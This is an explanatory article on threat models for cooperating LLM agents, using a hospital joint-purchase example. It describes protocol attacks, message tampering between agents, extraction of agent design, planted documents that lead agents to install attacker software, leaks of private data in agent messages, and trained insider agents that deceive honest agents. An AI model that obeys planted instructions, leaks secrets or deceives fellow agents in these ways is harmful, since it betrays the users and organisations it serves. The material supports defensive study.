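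A network provider that carried the hospitals' traffic during last year's purchase might therefore recognise this year's while the agents are still talking, though it probably couldn't have recognised last year's. In a closed testbed, Dangol also had an attacker predict a workflow's next actions from its start and then act first, for example by bidding on the same item. The attacker won essentially every high-value round. It was no longer an observer, because it acted on its prediction through its own channel. A pump maker that did the same might raise its prices before the hospitals published their tender.

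Dangol, an independent researcher, also compared agent traffic with that of ordinary company servers, and found that the servers' tasks were at least as easy to identify. Agent traffic is easier for others to observe, though, because agents from different organisations communicate across networks that outsiders run, while a company's servers usually communicate inside its own network. Dangol found 1,424 public addresses in a registry of agent services, and three hosting companies together handled connections to 75% of them. None of the three would see every conversation, but an observer could see a large share without being a government.

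Hiding these patterns takes much more data or time than hiding the text. In a test with six task classes, where guessing would be right 17% of the time, the classifier was still 99% accurate after message sizes were rounded up to standard lengths. Sending fixed-size messages at a steady pace from changing addresses lowered its accuracy to 37% but used 4.9 times the data. Only a constant stream of real and dummy messages from changing addresses reduced it to chance, and that used 16.2 times the data. Sending traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, took 22 times as long and left accuracy at 98%, or 65% with changing addresses as well. The hospitals could instead hold their discussion at a fixed hour each week, whether or not they had something to buy. This would hide when they had something to buy, but not the length of the discussion.

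### An attacker who carries every message

The strongest outside attacker controls the whole network. In 1983 Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described such an attacker precisely enough to support proofs, and protocol designers still use their model. Every message between honest parties passes through the attacker. The attacker can read, block, delay or replay a message, deliver it to the wrong person, or send a new one in anyone's name, but cannot break encryption.

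Formally, the attacker has a set of things it knows, and it can add to the set in only a few ways:

- It adds every message that anyone sends.
- It splits a message into its fields, or joins fields it knows into a new message.
- It encrypts anything in the set with any key in the set, and everyone's public keys are in it from the start.
- It decrypts something only if it has the matching private key.
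- It invents random numbers of its own, but cannot guess anyone else's.

A protocol keeps a value secret if no sequence of these steps, combined with any number of runs by the honest parties, puts that value in the set. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, defends the assumption of perfect encryption, arguing that no protocol could be secure without it and that the attacks of interest do not require breaking the encryption.

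An attacker who can block every message can always stop the hospitals from agreeing on a ceiling before the tender closes, so no protocol can guarantee availability in this model. The attacker can also replay an encrypted message without being able to read it. If hospital B sent "we accept €900" last year, and nothing ties that message to last year's discussion, the attacker can deliver it again this year.

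### How Lowe broke the Needham-Schroeder protocol

Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol in 1978 that lets two parties confirm each other's identity with public keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with B's public key, written PK(B), but only B can decrypt the result. Each party also invents a nonce, a random number it uses in one run only, so that an old message cannot pass for a new one. Leaving out the steps that fetch the public keys, the protocol has three messages:

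1. A → B: {A, Na}PK(B)
2. B → A: {Na, Nb}PK(A)
3. A → B: {Nb}PK(B)

A sends its name and its nonce Na in a form that only B can read. B returns Na, which shows A that B read the first message, and adds its own nonce Nb. A returns Nb, which is meant to show B that it is talking to A. Both now hold two numbers that nobody else should know, and they can make a key from them for the rest of the conversation.

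Gavin Lowe found an attack on it in 1995, 17 years after publication, as the tutorial *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols* (2017) recounts. Suppose a pump maker M has a public key of its own in the directory that the hospitals use. Hospital A's agent opens a connection with M to ask for a quote. M uses that connection to pose as A to hospital B:

1. A → M: {A, Na}PK(M)
2. M, posing as A → B: {A, Na}PK(B)
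3. B → M, posing as A: {Na, Nb}PK(A)
4. M → A: {Na, Nb}PK(A)
5. A → M: {Nb}PK(M)
6. M, posing as A → B: {Nb}PK(B)

M cannot read what it receives in step 3, because B encrypted it for A. It passes the message to A unchanged. A finds its own nonce inside, as it expects in a run with M, and cannot tell from the message that B wrote it. So A sends Nb back encrypted for M. M can now finish its run with B, and B believes that it is talking to A. If B makes a key from the two nonces and sends its budget under that key, M can read the budget.

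M did not break any encryption, but it needed A to start a run with it so that it could obtain Na in step 1. If M had no key in the directory, A would never encrypt a nonce for it. M could still invent a nonce and send it to B in A's name, but M would be unable to read B's reply, and A would reject the reply because it contained a nonce that A never sent.

Lowe's repair adds one field, the sender's name, to the second message:

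2. B → A: {B, Na, Nb}PK(A)

In step 4 of the attack, A would then find B's name in a run it had started with M, and would stop. M can't change the name because it can't open the message. Lowe, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996), used an automated checker on a small system to find the attack and confirm the repair, then proved that if the small system is secure, so is a system of any size. That proof assumed perfect encryption. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) showed that the repaired protocol withstands arbitrary active attacks when it uses standard encryption methods that have their own security proofs.

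An attacker model that specifies only that the attacker controls the network is therefore incomplete. Dolev and Yao let their attacker be a legitimate user who can start conversations, but a designer who imagines an outsider intercepting messages will easily forget this. M is outside the purchasing group but is listed in the key directory. The hospitals' threat model has to specify who can register a key, and whether an agent that talks to suppliers uses the same key within the group.

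### Intercepting messages between LLM agents

Many agent systems have weaker protection than the flawed 1978 protocol. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that messages between agents typically carry no cryptographic proof of their origin, and that agents often recognise each other by role descriptions and the course of the conversation. An attacker can imitate both in plain text.

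*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025) introduced the Agent-in-the-Middle attack, in which the attacker intercepts and changes the messages between one victim agent and the others without taking over any agent. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) used a version meant to make the whole system refuse its task, and measured success as the share of queries refused. In the hospital example, a carrier that tampers with one hospital's connection could make the system refuse the joint purchase without knowing any budget.

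An LLM agent makes the interceptor's job easier in one respect, because it accepts any readable sentence, whereas a program that expects a number in a fixed position will often reject a clumsy alteration. He, Xing and colleagues (2025) observe in *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* that most frameworks let agents act on a message without checking it. They add that designers can restrict what an agent may send, for instance by allowing a programming agent to send only code. The hospitals' agents write free text, so a carrier could change a request for 40 pumps to 400, and the message would still look ordinary.

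A monitor tested only against crude tampering may seem more effective than it is. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) reports that systems easily detect the Agent-in-the-Middle attack because the inserted text openly tries to persuade the recipient. The paper proposes stealthier tampering that adapts over several rounds. As with the insider that Ju and colleagues trained, the attacker prepares differently but holds the same position in the system.

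Signatures let a recipient verify who wrote a message and that nobody has changed it, so they would expose both kinds of tampering. *MIRROR* (2026) objects that each agent would need a private key that someone has to issue, store and replace, inside software that is prone to leaking the data it holds. It proposes instead sending each message over several routes and relying on a quorum of them to preserve it. This works only if the routes are independent, because a company that carries all the copies can change them all. Dangol found concentration among hosting companies, which suggests that independent routes may be hard to obtain. *MIRROR* offers no protection against a compromised agent, since every route would deliver the agent's false message unchanged.

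Signatures between agents also do not protect the connection between an agent and a remote model it calls, so a threat model that covers only the links between agents is incomplete. He and colleagues count network attacks on this connection among the threats. The agent's next message comes from the model, so if an interceptor alters the model's reply, the hospital's agent will sign the altered text as its own.

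### Users who ask and suppliers who plant

A user can attack a system without access to its network. The weakest attacker described by He and colleagues is a black-box attacker, who behaves like any other user and knows nothing of the system's configuration. Such a user may still extract the system's design. *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists the targets as the agents' instructions, tasks and tool specifications, and the topology. Its test on a financial analysis application on Coze, a platform for building agents, revealed the tools of three agents. These were standard plug-ins of the platform, so the information had little value in itself, but a competitor could use the same access to look for private instructions.

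Defences against this kind of extraction depend heavily on the attacker's position. The attacker in *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (2026) works only from queries and answers, while the one in *WebWeaver* (2026) is a participant who controls one agent and asks its neighbours for context. *Illusion* describes an earlier defence, MIRAGE, in which the defender rewrites the transcript and shows the fabricated version. This may mislead a user who sees only what the system displays, but it would not mislead an observer who copied the real messages from the network.

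A content supplier has even less contact with the system and may never communicate with it directly. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) measured what such an attacker can do. The attacker could add text to a collection of documents that an agent consults, but had no access to the models' weights or to the method that selects documents. The goal was to make an agent install software that gave the attacker control of the machine, while the user still received the expected answer.

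They compared three routes on 18 models. In the first, a user put the harmful request directly to an agent that could run commands. In the second, an innocent user asked a question, and the agent retrieved the planted document while answering it. The third used two agents. One dealt with the user and the documents and passed the request to the other, which could run commands but had no direct contact with the outside world.

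| Route | Who supplies the harmful text | Models that carried out the request |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | a user | 94.4% (17 of 18) |
| Planted document, one agent | a content supplier | 83.3% (15 of 18) |
| Planted document, relayed to a second agent | a content supplier | 100% (18 of 18) |

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that the models treat requests from fellow agents as trustworthy. Part of the result may also be because the second agent receives only what the first passes on and cannot examine the document behind the request. The last two rows differ by three models, and the percentages are shares of models, so they don't show how often a single attempt would succeed. The models date from July 2025 and the applications were built for the experiment, but the design of the comparison, which tests the same request with and without a second agent in between, carries over to newer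 systems. Yang and colleagues recommend comparisons of this kind because a failure in a system with several agents may have nothing to do with the number of agents.

A hospital might split its agent in two, with one part that reads supplier catalogues and another that can place orders. A pump maker that plants instructions in its catalogue could still reach the ordering part through the reading part, even though the ordering part never opens a web page.

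### What encryption and authentication stop

In this section, encryption means that only the sender and the final recipient can read a message. Authentication means that each message carries a signature covering its sender, its recipient and the discussion it belongs to.

| Outsider | Effect of encryption | Effect of authentication | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer on the network | hides the text | none | inferring tasks and contacts from sizes, timing and addresses |
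| Interceptor without a registered key | hides the text | exposes forged, altered and replayed messages | blocking or delaying messages |
| Interceptor with a registered key | hides messages meant for others | stops it posing as someone else | lying under its own name |
| User | none | shows which account asked | extracting the design, or persuading an agent |
| Content supplier | none | can show who published a document | planting instructions or false claims in it |

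Ordinary TLS gives the hospitals less protection than the table describes. It encrypts each connection separately and detects tampering on that connection, so it stops the carrier from changing 40 into 400. But because the coordinator decrypts every message, the receiving hospital can check only that the coordinator sent it. If each hospital signed its own messages, the receiver could also check which hospital wrote them, provided the signatures covered the names and the discussion as well as the text. Lowe's attack shows why they must cover all three.

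The last two rows are harder because every message is authentic. When a hospital's agent repeats a catalogue's false claim about a pump, the agent did write that message and its signature is valid. Yang and colleagues note that an exchange can be valid at each step and still become unsafe when a summary or handover loses the origin of the information. One remedy is to mark every passage that came from outside and have the ordering agent treat it as information only, never as an instruction. Agents have to keep the mark each time they summarise or reword the passage, which they do in every round of a free-text discussion.

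## When a participant follows the rules and tries to learn secrets

Encryption doesn't protect a message from its recipient, and any of the seven hospitals could be a passive participant. The group therefore has to arrange the computation so that the messages each hospital receives reveal little about the others' budgets.

### Adding budgets without showing them

Suppose three of the hospitals, A, B and C, want to know how much they can spend together. Their budgets are 10, 20 and 60 thousand euros. Each pair first agrees on a random number, called a mask, over a private connection. One hospital in the pair adds the mask to its budget and the other subtracts it. A and B draw 7, A and C draw −4, and B and C draw 9.

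| Hospital | Budget | Masks | Number it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | + 7 − 4 | 13 |
| B | 20 | − 7 + 9 | 22 |
| C | 60 | + 4 − 9 | 55 |

The three numbers add up to 90, the true total, because every mask is added once and subtracted once. The hospitals calculate modulo 1,000, so numbers wrap round after 999 and −4 becomes 996. With wrapping, a mask drawn evenly from 0 to 999 makes every masked number equally likely, whatever the budget. The modulus has to be larger than any possible total, or the total would wrap round.

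An observer who reads 13, 22 and 55 learns only that the budgets add up to 90. Budgets of 30, 30 and 30 would have produced the same numbers if the masks had been 0, −17 and −8. Every set of three budgets that adds up to 90 could have produced these numbers, each with exactly 1,000 choices of masks, so the numbers give no reason to prefer one set to another.

Hospital A knows more, because it knows its own masks. It can remove them from the other two messages, which leaves 29 for B (B's budget plus the mask that B and C share) and 51 for C (C's budget minus the same mask). A doesn't know that mask, so it learns only that B's and C's budgets total 80. If A and B pool what they know, they have all three masks and can work out that C's budget is 60.

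They didn't need the masks for that, since 90 − 10 − 20 is also 60. When n participants compute an exact sum, any n − 1 of them can find the last input by subtracting their own from the sum, and no protocol can prevent this. Other results may reveal less. If seven hospitals compute the median of their price limits and six of them pool their figures, they learn the seventh limit exactly only if it is the median. Otherwise they learn only whether it lies above or below the middle two of their own.

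Repeated sums can also reveal an input. If C withdraws and the other two add up the same budgets again, an observer who saw both totals, 90 and 30, knows that C's budget was 60. Each run meets the definition of security against a passive attacker, but that definition covers only a single run.

### Which hospitals must share masks

With seven hospitals there are 21 pairs, and some of them may have no private connection. Gupta, Katz and Chopra (2018), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy in Distributed Average Consensus*, worked out what happens when only some pairs share masks. They treat the participants as a network in which two members are neighbours if they have a private link. Their definition compares two sets of budgets, s and s′, that are the same for every member of the coalition and have the same total for the honest members. The protocol is private against the coalition C if

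View_C(s) and View_C(s′) have the same distribution

for every such pair. Whatever the coalition sees is then equally likely under both sets of budgets, so it learns only the honest members' total. This holds however much computing power the coalition has and whatever it knew about the honest members beforehand.

Gupta and colleagues prove that the masked sum meets this definition unless the coalition cuts the network, meaning that removing its members splits the honest members into separate groups. Suppose the seven hospitals form a ring and each shares masks only with its two neighbours. One curious hospital cannot cut the ring, but two can, and if they are the neighbours of a third hospital, they know both of its masks and therefore its budget. If every pair shares a mask, no coalition can cut the network, and only a coalition of six learns an individual budget.

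When a coalition cuts the network, it learns the total of each group it separates. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, three curious members of a network of ten split the other seven into groups of two, one and four. The coalition learns the value of the member left alone. The two in the pair each have an honest neighbour, so their individual values stay hidden, but the coalition learns their total. Gupta and colleagues sometimes describe the condition for full privacy as every honest member having an honest neighbour, though their example shows that this protects individual values and not group totals.

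The proof assumes that nobody else can read a mask while the two hospitals agree on it. If the hospitals exchanged their masks through the coordinator service, the company would read 7 and −4, subtract them from 13 and learn A's budget. The hospitals would need to encrypt the masks with keys that the coordinator doesn't hold. They could then send the masked numbers unencrypted, which takes less work than encrypting every message.

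### Averaging with neighbours

The masked sum needs somebody to add up the numbers. Networks of sensors or power generators often have no central point that could do so, and their members use average consensus instead. Each member repeatedly moves its value towards those of its neighbours until they all hold the average. Ruan, Ahmad and Wang (2017), in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Average Consensus*, give a common form of the rule:

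xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) + ε Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k))

Here xᵢ(k) is member i's value after k rounds, the sum runs over its neighbours, aᵢⱼ is the weight it gives neighbour j, and ε is a small step size. If the three hospitals are all neighbours, with weights of 1 and ε = ¼, their values go from 10, 20 and 60 to 25, 27.5 and 37.5 after one round. The total is still 90. Each value's distance from the average of 30 shrinks by three quarters every round, so after five rounds all three values are within 0.03 of the average.

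This plain version offers no privacy, because in the first round each hospital sends its neighbours its starting value, which is the secret. A hospital can sometimes also work out the starting value of one it never talks to. Suppose A and C both talk only to B, and B sends A 20 in the first round and 27.5 in the second. A knows the rule, so it multiplies the change of 7.5 by four to get 30, which is the sum of the two neighbours' differences from B. A's value was 10 below B's, so C's was 40 above it, and C must have started with 60.

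Networks with one-way links use a variant called push-sum. Every member keeps two numbers, its value and a counter that starts at 1. In each round it splits both numbers in the same proportions and sends the pieces to its neighbours. Dividing value by counter gives each member an estimate of the average. No member sends its whole value, but a neighbour can recover it from the first message, as Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dynamics-Based Algorithm-Level Privacy Preservation for Push-Sum Average Consensus*. If A's value is 10 and it sends a third of each number, the neighbour receives 3.33 and 0.33, and dividing them gives 10.

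Gupta and colleagues avoid the problem by combining the two methods. The members first mask their inputs, then run any averaging algorithm on the masked numbers, scaled and reduced so that the result is correct. The proof already assumes that the averaging reveals every masked number to everyone, so it holds whichever algorithm they choose.

### The observer's view and the participant's view

Other researchers have tried to build the protection into the averaging. Their work shows most clearly why a proof against one kind of passive attacker may not cover another. The table compares what hospital C sees as a curious participant with what a network provider sees if the hospitals average without encryption.

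| Information | Observer on the network | Curious hospital C |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between A and B | yes | no |
| Messages to and from C | yes | yes |
| C's starting value and random choices | no | yes |
| Settings that all members share and outsiders don't know | no | yes |

The eavesdropper and the curious members each see something the other doesn't. Cheng and colleagues call the eavesdropper generally more devastating because it reads every link, though they note that it doesn't know the curious members' own starting values.

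One averaging rule is safe against curious members but fails against an observer. In the opening rounds, each member sends its neighbours random multiples of its value, adds what it receives and subtracts what it sends. Suppose A starts with 10, receives 4 from B and 33 from C, and sends 25 to B and −12 to C. Its new value is 10 + (4 + 33) − (25 − 12) = 34. After the opening rounds, the members switch to ordinary push-sum, and an observer who reads A's messages can then work out A's current value.

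An observer can then take A's final value, subtract the numbers A received and add back the numbers it sent to get A's starting value: 34 − 37 + 13 = 10. C also knows the final value, but it never saw the 4 and the 25 that passed between A and B. As far as C can tell, A might have started with 5 more and B with 5 less, with the numbers they exchanged making up the difference.

The same argument explains why A needs at least one neighbour outside the coalition. If B and C are both curious and pool what they have seen, no payment is missing from the account. Cheng and colleagues prove both halves of this condition for their method. *Privacy-Preserving Push-sum Average Consensus via State Decomposition* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2020) does the same for a method in which each member splits its value into two parts and exchanges only one with others. Ruan and colleagues find the same condition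 for a method based on encryption, and add that a second curious neighbour protects A as well as an honest one does, provided the two curious neighbours don't share what they know.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that someone who trusts nobody else in the network could add a second agent of their own to serve as the honest neighbour. This gives limited protection, because if all the others collude, they still learn the total that the two agents hold. If the second agent enters zero and the others know it, that total is the secret. If it enters a random number, the group's average is wrong.

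Privacy methods that protect only against curious members can fail against an eavesdropper. Chen and colleagues wrote an algorithm that lets an eavesdropper keep a running account of each member, and applied it to two such methods from earlier publications. In a simulated network of five members, the eavesdropper's estimate settled on the true starting value under both methods.

To stop the observer, Cheng and colleagues multiply each opening change by a number σ that all members know and the observer doesn't. But a curious member could give σ to the network provider, who could then complete every account. The paper proves security against curious members and against an eavesdropper separately, so neither theorem covers the two working together. The combined method of Gupta and colleagues is secure against this pair as long as the masks are sent privately, because the curious members then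 already see everything the observer could add.

The terminology makes such gaps harder to notice. Ruan and colleagues define a curious member and an eavesdropper separately but, for simplicity, call both honest-but-curious. Chen and colleagues assume their eavesdropper knows the weight on every link, while the eavesdropper in Cheng and colleagues sees only the messages, which contain the product of weight and value.

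### What counts as learning a secret

Papers on average consensus also differ in what they mean by privacy. Gupta and colleagues observe that many of them call an input private if the attacker cannot calculate it exactly, which is much weaker than requiring that the attacker learn nothing beyond the total.

The encrypted method of Ruan and colleagues illustrates the difference. When A and B are neighbours, B learns A's value minus its own, multiplied by a random factor that only A knows. The proof shows that B always has one equation too few to solve for A's starting value. But the factor is always at least 0 and below 1. If A holds 10, B holds 20 and A draws 0.6, B reads 0.6 × (10 − 20) = −6. B can conclude that A's budget is more than 6 below its own, and therefore under 14. From the total alone, B could have learned only that A and C hold 70 together.

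Cheng and colleagues use a stricter test, which requires that the attacker be unable to narrow the secret to any finite range. Their method passes this test against an observer, but in the minimal case that the theorem covers, the observer lacks only one number, σ. Each hospital's starting value is its value after one round minus σ times a change that the observer can calculate. If A's value after one round is 58 and the change is 24, its starting value could be anything, depending on σ. Once the observer finds A's budget of 10 in a published account, it knows that σ is 2 and can calculate the budgets of B and C. With the masked sum, it could calculate from A's budget only that B and C hold 80 together.

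Chen and colleagues use an even weaker test for eavesdroppers. It covers only an eavesdropper that runs the paper's own estimating algorithm, and it requires only that this eavesdropper's error can always become large with some probability. A system would pass even if the eavesdropper's estimate was nearly right most of the time and occasionally far off. Gupta and colleagues' definition is the safest to require in a threat model, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker analyses its data or what else it knows.

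### LLM agents that give secrets away

Protecting the hospitals' budgets while summing them doesn't help if an agent also writes its hospital's budget in a message. Agents in the *AgentLeak* benchmark of El Yagoubi and colleagues often disclosed other private data this way.

Each scenario gives the agents a store of typically 29 sensitive facts and a task that needs about three of them. Two specialists in the relevant field rated which facts were necessary. For example, an agent that books appointments needs a patient's name and preferences but not the diagnosis. The benchmark counts a leak whenever an unnecessary fact appears in a message, in shared memory or in the final answer. Paraphrases count too, and they made up 82% of the leaks. Each multi-agent run had only two agents.

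Half the scenarios had no attacker. In a quarter, a weak attacker planted content in web pages, documents or replies from outside services. In the remaining quarter, a strong attacker controlled a tool, a software component or an agent's role.

| Attacker | Runs | Leak in final answer | Leak in messages | Leak in shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,485 | 26.6% | 69.3% | 46.4% |
| Weak | 1,234 | 28.4% | 70.6% | 48.2% |
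| Strong | 1,230 | 26.8% | 66.3% | 45.9% |

Adding an attacker made almost no difference to how often something leaked. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe their attacker levels as ranging from passive observation to active compromise, but no level has an attacker that only reads. The runs without an attacker come closest to that case, because a passive participant doesn't change the run. In roughly seven out of ten of those runs, an agent that kept its messages would have held something it didn't need to know.

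In a smaller sample without attackers, four popular frameworks for building agents leaked through messages in 28% to 35% of runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the higher overall figure of 68.8% to the attacks, but their own result of 69.3% without an attacker rules this out. The gap probably comes from differences between the two sets of tests. They also report that attacks succeeded in 79.9% of cases, but that figure counts any leak in an attacked run, including leaks that would have happened anyway, so it is weak evidence of how much the attacks added.

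In 41.7% of all runs, information leaked through the messages or shared memory but not the final answer. These hidden leaks occurred in 62.4% of healthcare runs and 24.6% of corporate runs. About six in ten of the runs that leaked anywhere would have passed a check of the final answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked through messages in 28.1% of runs and Mistral Large in 96.2%. All five models leaked more often in messages than in final answers.

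Filtering the final answer does not stop participants from reading secrets in internal channels. In a set of tests without attackers, one filter cut leaks in final answers from 48% to 1% but left leaks in internal channels at 31%. Instructions to respect privacy lowered internal leaks only to 29%. A prototype that removed unnecessary facts from messages and shared memory worked much better. In 120 scenarios, it reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Forbidding agents to share any sensitive data hurt task completion far more. In 50 scenarios designed to test this rule, agents completed only 35% to 65% of their tasks.

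El Yagoubi and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the LLM that judges the messages misses 7.4% of leaks, but it also wrongly flags 4.8% of harmless passages, which pushes the rates up. The models tested are older than those now in use. The agents in each pair also worked for the same side, so they had little reason to hold anything back. Agents that represent rival hospitals might be more guarded, though the agents they talk to would have more reason to ask.

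For the pump purchase, keeping the secret from the agent is a more reliable protection. An ordinary program at each hospital could hold the budget, exchange the masks and send the masked number, while the LLM agent discusses models, delivery dates and maintenance without the budget in its instructions. The agent then has no budget figure to reveal, but it may still give hints, for instance by repeatedly steering the group towards cheaper pumps.

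## When a participant breaks the rules

In the masked sum, hospital A has a budget of 10 thousand euros and should send 13. If it sends 113 instead, the three numbers add up to 190, and the average is 63.3 thousand rather than 30 thousand. B and C cannot tell, because an honest hospital with a budget of 110 thousand and the same masks would also have sent 113. The masks that hide A's budget also hide its lie, so privacy against passive members gives no protection here.

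Under the definition for active attackers, A has only entered a false input, which the ideal run also allows. But the protocol fails the definition if A sends its number last, because A can read 22 and 55 from the others and choose the total, for instance by sending 123 to make it 200. The hospitals could prevent this by first publishing commitments, which are sealed numbers that a hospital can open later but cannot change. A would then have to choose its number before seeing the others' numbers, though it could still choose 113. It could also refuse to open its number after the others had opened theirs. A would then know that B and C hold 80 together, while B and C would have two numbers whose masks don't cancel.

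A can also send 13 to B and 113 to C, so that B calculates an average of 30 and C calculates 63.3. If B and C compare the numbers they received from A, C reports 113. B, which received 13, can't tell whether A sent two different numbers or C is lying.

### Three hospitals and one liar

Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease stated this difficulty in 1982 as the Byzantine generals problem. Several generals surround a city, and one of them, the commander, sends the others an order to attack or retreat. Some generals are traitors, and the commander may be one of them. A solution must ensure that all loyal generals follow the same order, and that they follow the commander's order if the commander is loyal.

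Suppose hospital A chairs the purchase and tells B and C whether to bid or wait. B and C then tell each other what they heard.

| Who lies | A tells B | A tells C | C tells B that A said |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | bid | bid | wait |
| A | bid | wait | wait |

B hears "bid" from A and "wait" from C whether the liar is A or C. If C is lying, A is honest, so B must bid. B can't tell the two cases apart, so it must also bid when A is lying. But in that case C hears "wait" from A and "bid" from B, just as it would if A were honest and B were lying, so C must wait. When A lies, then, the two honest hospitals, B and C, do opposite things.

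More rounds of messages don't help, because the liar can keep sending what an honest hospital would send in the other case. Lamport and colleagues warned readers to be suspicious of this informal argument and referred them to their rigorous 1980 proof.

The result extends to larger groups. Suppose six hospitals had a method that withstood two liars. Three hospitals could use it by each running the programs of two of the six. A single dishonest hospital would control only two of the six programs, so the method would work, and three hospitals would have withstood one liar after all. The same reasoning rules out every group of 3f members or fewer. With unsigned messages, a group that has f liars therefore needs

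n ≥ 3f + 1

The seven hospitals can withstand two liars but not three, which would take ten hospitals.

Four members can withstand one liar by taking a majority. The chair tells the other three, each of them passes on what it heard, and each accepts the majority of its three reports. If the chair is honest, the liar can falsify only one of each honest member's three reports. If the chair lies, the other three are honest and hold the same three reports, so they reach the same result, provided they have a fixed rule for when all three differ. Two liars among seven require a third round, in which members pass on what others passed on, and a single announcement then takes 156 messages.

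Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives unaltered, that the recipient knows who sent it, and that members notice when a message is missing. If the hospitals' coordinator relays unsigned messages, it can violate the first two assumptions by telling B and C different things in A's name, even when all seven hospitals are honest. The limit of two liars therefore applies only if the coordinator is honest or the hospitals connect to each other directly.

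### What signatures change

If every hospital signs its messages, C can't claim that A said "wait" unless A signed that message. When A sends conflicting orders, B and C can prove that A lied by exchanging their signed copies. They then follow a rule fixed in advance, such as waiting. Three hospitals can therefore withstand one liar, and Lamport and colleagues show that signatures let honest members agree on what the chair said however many liars there are. The problem only makes sense with at least two honest members, so seven hospitals can withstand at most five liars.

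Agreement on who said what does not guarantee a good decision. If four of the seven hospitals lie and the group decides by majority vote, the three honest hospitals will agree on the tally, but the liars will decide the outcome. To ensure that honest members win the vote when they all want the same thing, the group needs n ≥ 2f + 1, which allows at most three liars among seven. These limits also assume that messages arrive within a known time, which depends on the attacker's control over timing.

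### Discarding extreme values

The hospitals can also prevent a liar from sending different numbers to different hospitals by having everyone post to a board that all seven read. Each hospital then has the same list, so applying any fixed rule to it gives all of them the same result. A dishonest hospital can still post a false number of its own.

Suppose the five honest hospitals propose price ceilings of €900, €920, €950, €980 and €1,000 per pump, and two liars each propose €2,000. The honest proposals average €950, but the average of all seven is €1,250. If the rule discards the two highest and two lowest proposals, the remaining three average €977, so the liars raise the result by €27.

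Discarding f numbers from each end always keeps the result within the range of the honest numbers. If a remaining number were higher than every honest one, the two numbers discarded above it would be too, so there would be three liars instead of two. With three liars, the rule discards three numbers from each end and leaves the median, which is still within the honest range. With four, it leaves nothing. The rule can also hurt honest members, because it ignores a small hospital that truly can't pay more than €500.

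Members that talk only to their neighbours can use a similar method while averaging. Heath LeBlanc and colleagues analysed one such method in 2013, assuming that attackers must tell all their neighbours the same thing. In each round, a member discards the f highest values above its own and the f lowest values below its own, then averages the rest with its own value. If all seven hospitals are neighbours, the honest ones reach agreement even if three of the seven lie.

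In sparser networks, the method can fail even when the network is well connected. Suppose six hospitals form two groups of three, and each hospital has links to the other two in its group and to one hospital in the other group. This network would stay connected if any two hospitals left. One group starts at €900, the other at €1,000, and f is 1. Every hospital then discards the only value it receives from the other group, so the two groups never agree, even though nobody is lying. Roughly, LeBlanc and colleagues require that, for any two separate groups in the network, at least one has members who each hear from more than f participants outside their group.

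Discarding extreme numbers does not work with the masked sum, because a masked number may look extreme whatever the actual budget is. To keep their budgets private and also protect against false numbers, the hospitals would have to calculate the median or trimmed average inside a secure protocol.

### Agents that can change their minds

The bounds above limit the number of liars and rest on the assumption that the other members follow the agreed program, whatever the liars tell them. But an LLM agent may change its vote because of the liars' messages.

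Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a game in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*. Agents start at whole-number positions between 0 and 20 and try to gather at one position within ten rounds. In each round, every agent sends a short message and chooses a new position. Three honest agents running on GPT-4o played with one insider. Each honest agent was instructed to be stubborn, suggestible or neutral, and Sun and colleagues ran 50 games with each of the ten possible mixes.

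The honest agents agreed in 95% of games when the fourth player was also honest, 86% when it was an insider instructed to prevent agreement, and 83% when the insider had learned by trial and error. With 500 games per insider, the gap between 86% and 83% could easily be chance. The effect also depended on the honest agents' personalities. With two stubborn agents and a suggestible one, the trained insider lowered agreement from 96% to 70%. With two stubborn agents and a neutral one, agreement was higher with the insider (96%) than without it (82%).

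That insider chose only a position, which the software inserted into a ready-made sentence, so it had little opportunity to persuade. Ju and colleagues, from the same research group, trained an insider to choose its words and position together. Against honest agents running on Qwen3.5-9B, it lowered agreement in the same game from 45.8% to 14.0%. An insider that had learned only which positions to take, while another model wrote its messages, lowered it to 23.2%, and one that always declared the extreme position farthest from the others lowered it to 24.4%. Learning to choose words as well as positions therefore reduced agreement more than choosing positions alone.

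The honest LLM agents in this second study failed to agree in more than half of the games even without an attacker, whereas programs running a classical agreement method always agree when no participant lies. An attacker is therefore not the only possible cause when LLM agents fail to agree.

### Why a bound on votes does not bound influence

Ju and colleagues' debate experiment shows the gap more clearly. One insider among four agents cut accuracy from 69% to 25%, although one liar among four is within the classical limit (4 ≥ 3 × 1 + 1). The insider had no vote and changed the result by changing the honest agents' answers.

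Byzantine bounds assume that liars do not change how honest members vote. If f liars persuade k honest members, they control f + k votes, which is a majority when f + k is more than half of the n members. One dishonest hospital among seven needs to persuade three others. Limiting f does not limit k, which depends on how persuasive the liars are and how easily honest members change their votes.

In one debate, an honest agent correctly answered that 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 10, but changed its answer after the insider claimed that they add up to 12. Ju and colleagues found that the insider had learned to present derivations that appeared to support the wrong answer, assert it confidently, and claim that the group had already agreed.

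The experiment favoured the insider in one respect, because one of the three honest agents was instructed to be extremely suggestible. However, a different agent gave way on the sum. The attack's effectiveness also varied by model. In the positions game, it was the strongest attack tested against four of six other models but had no effect on Gemma-3-12B.

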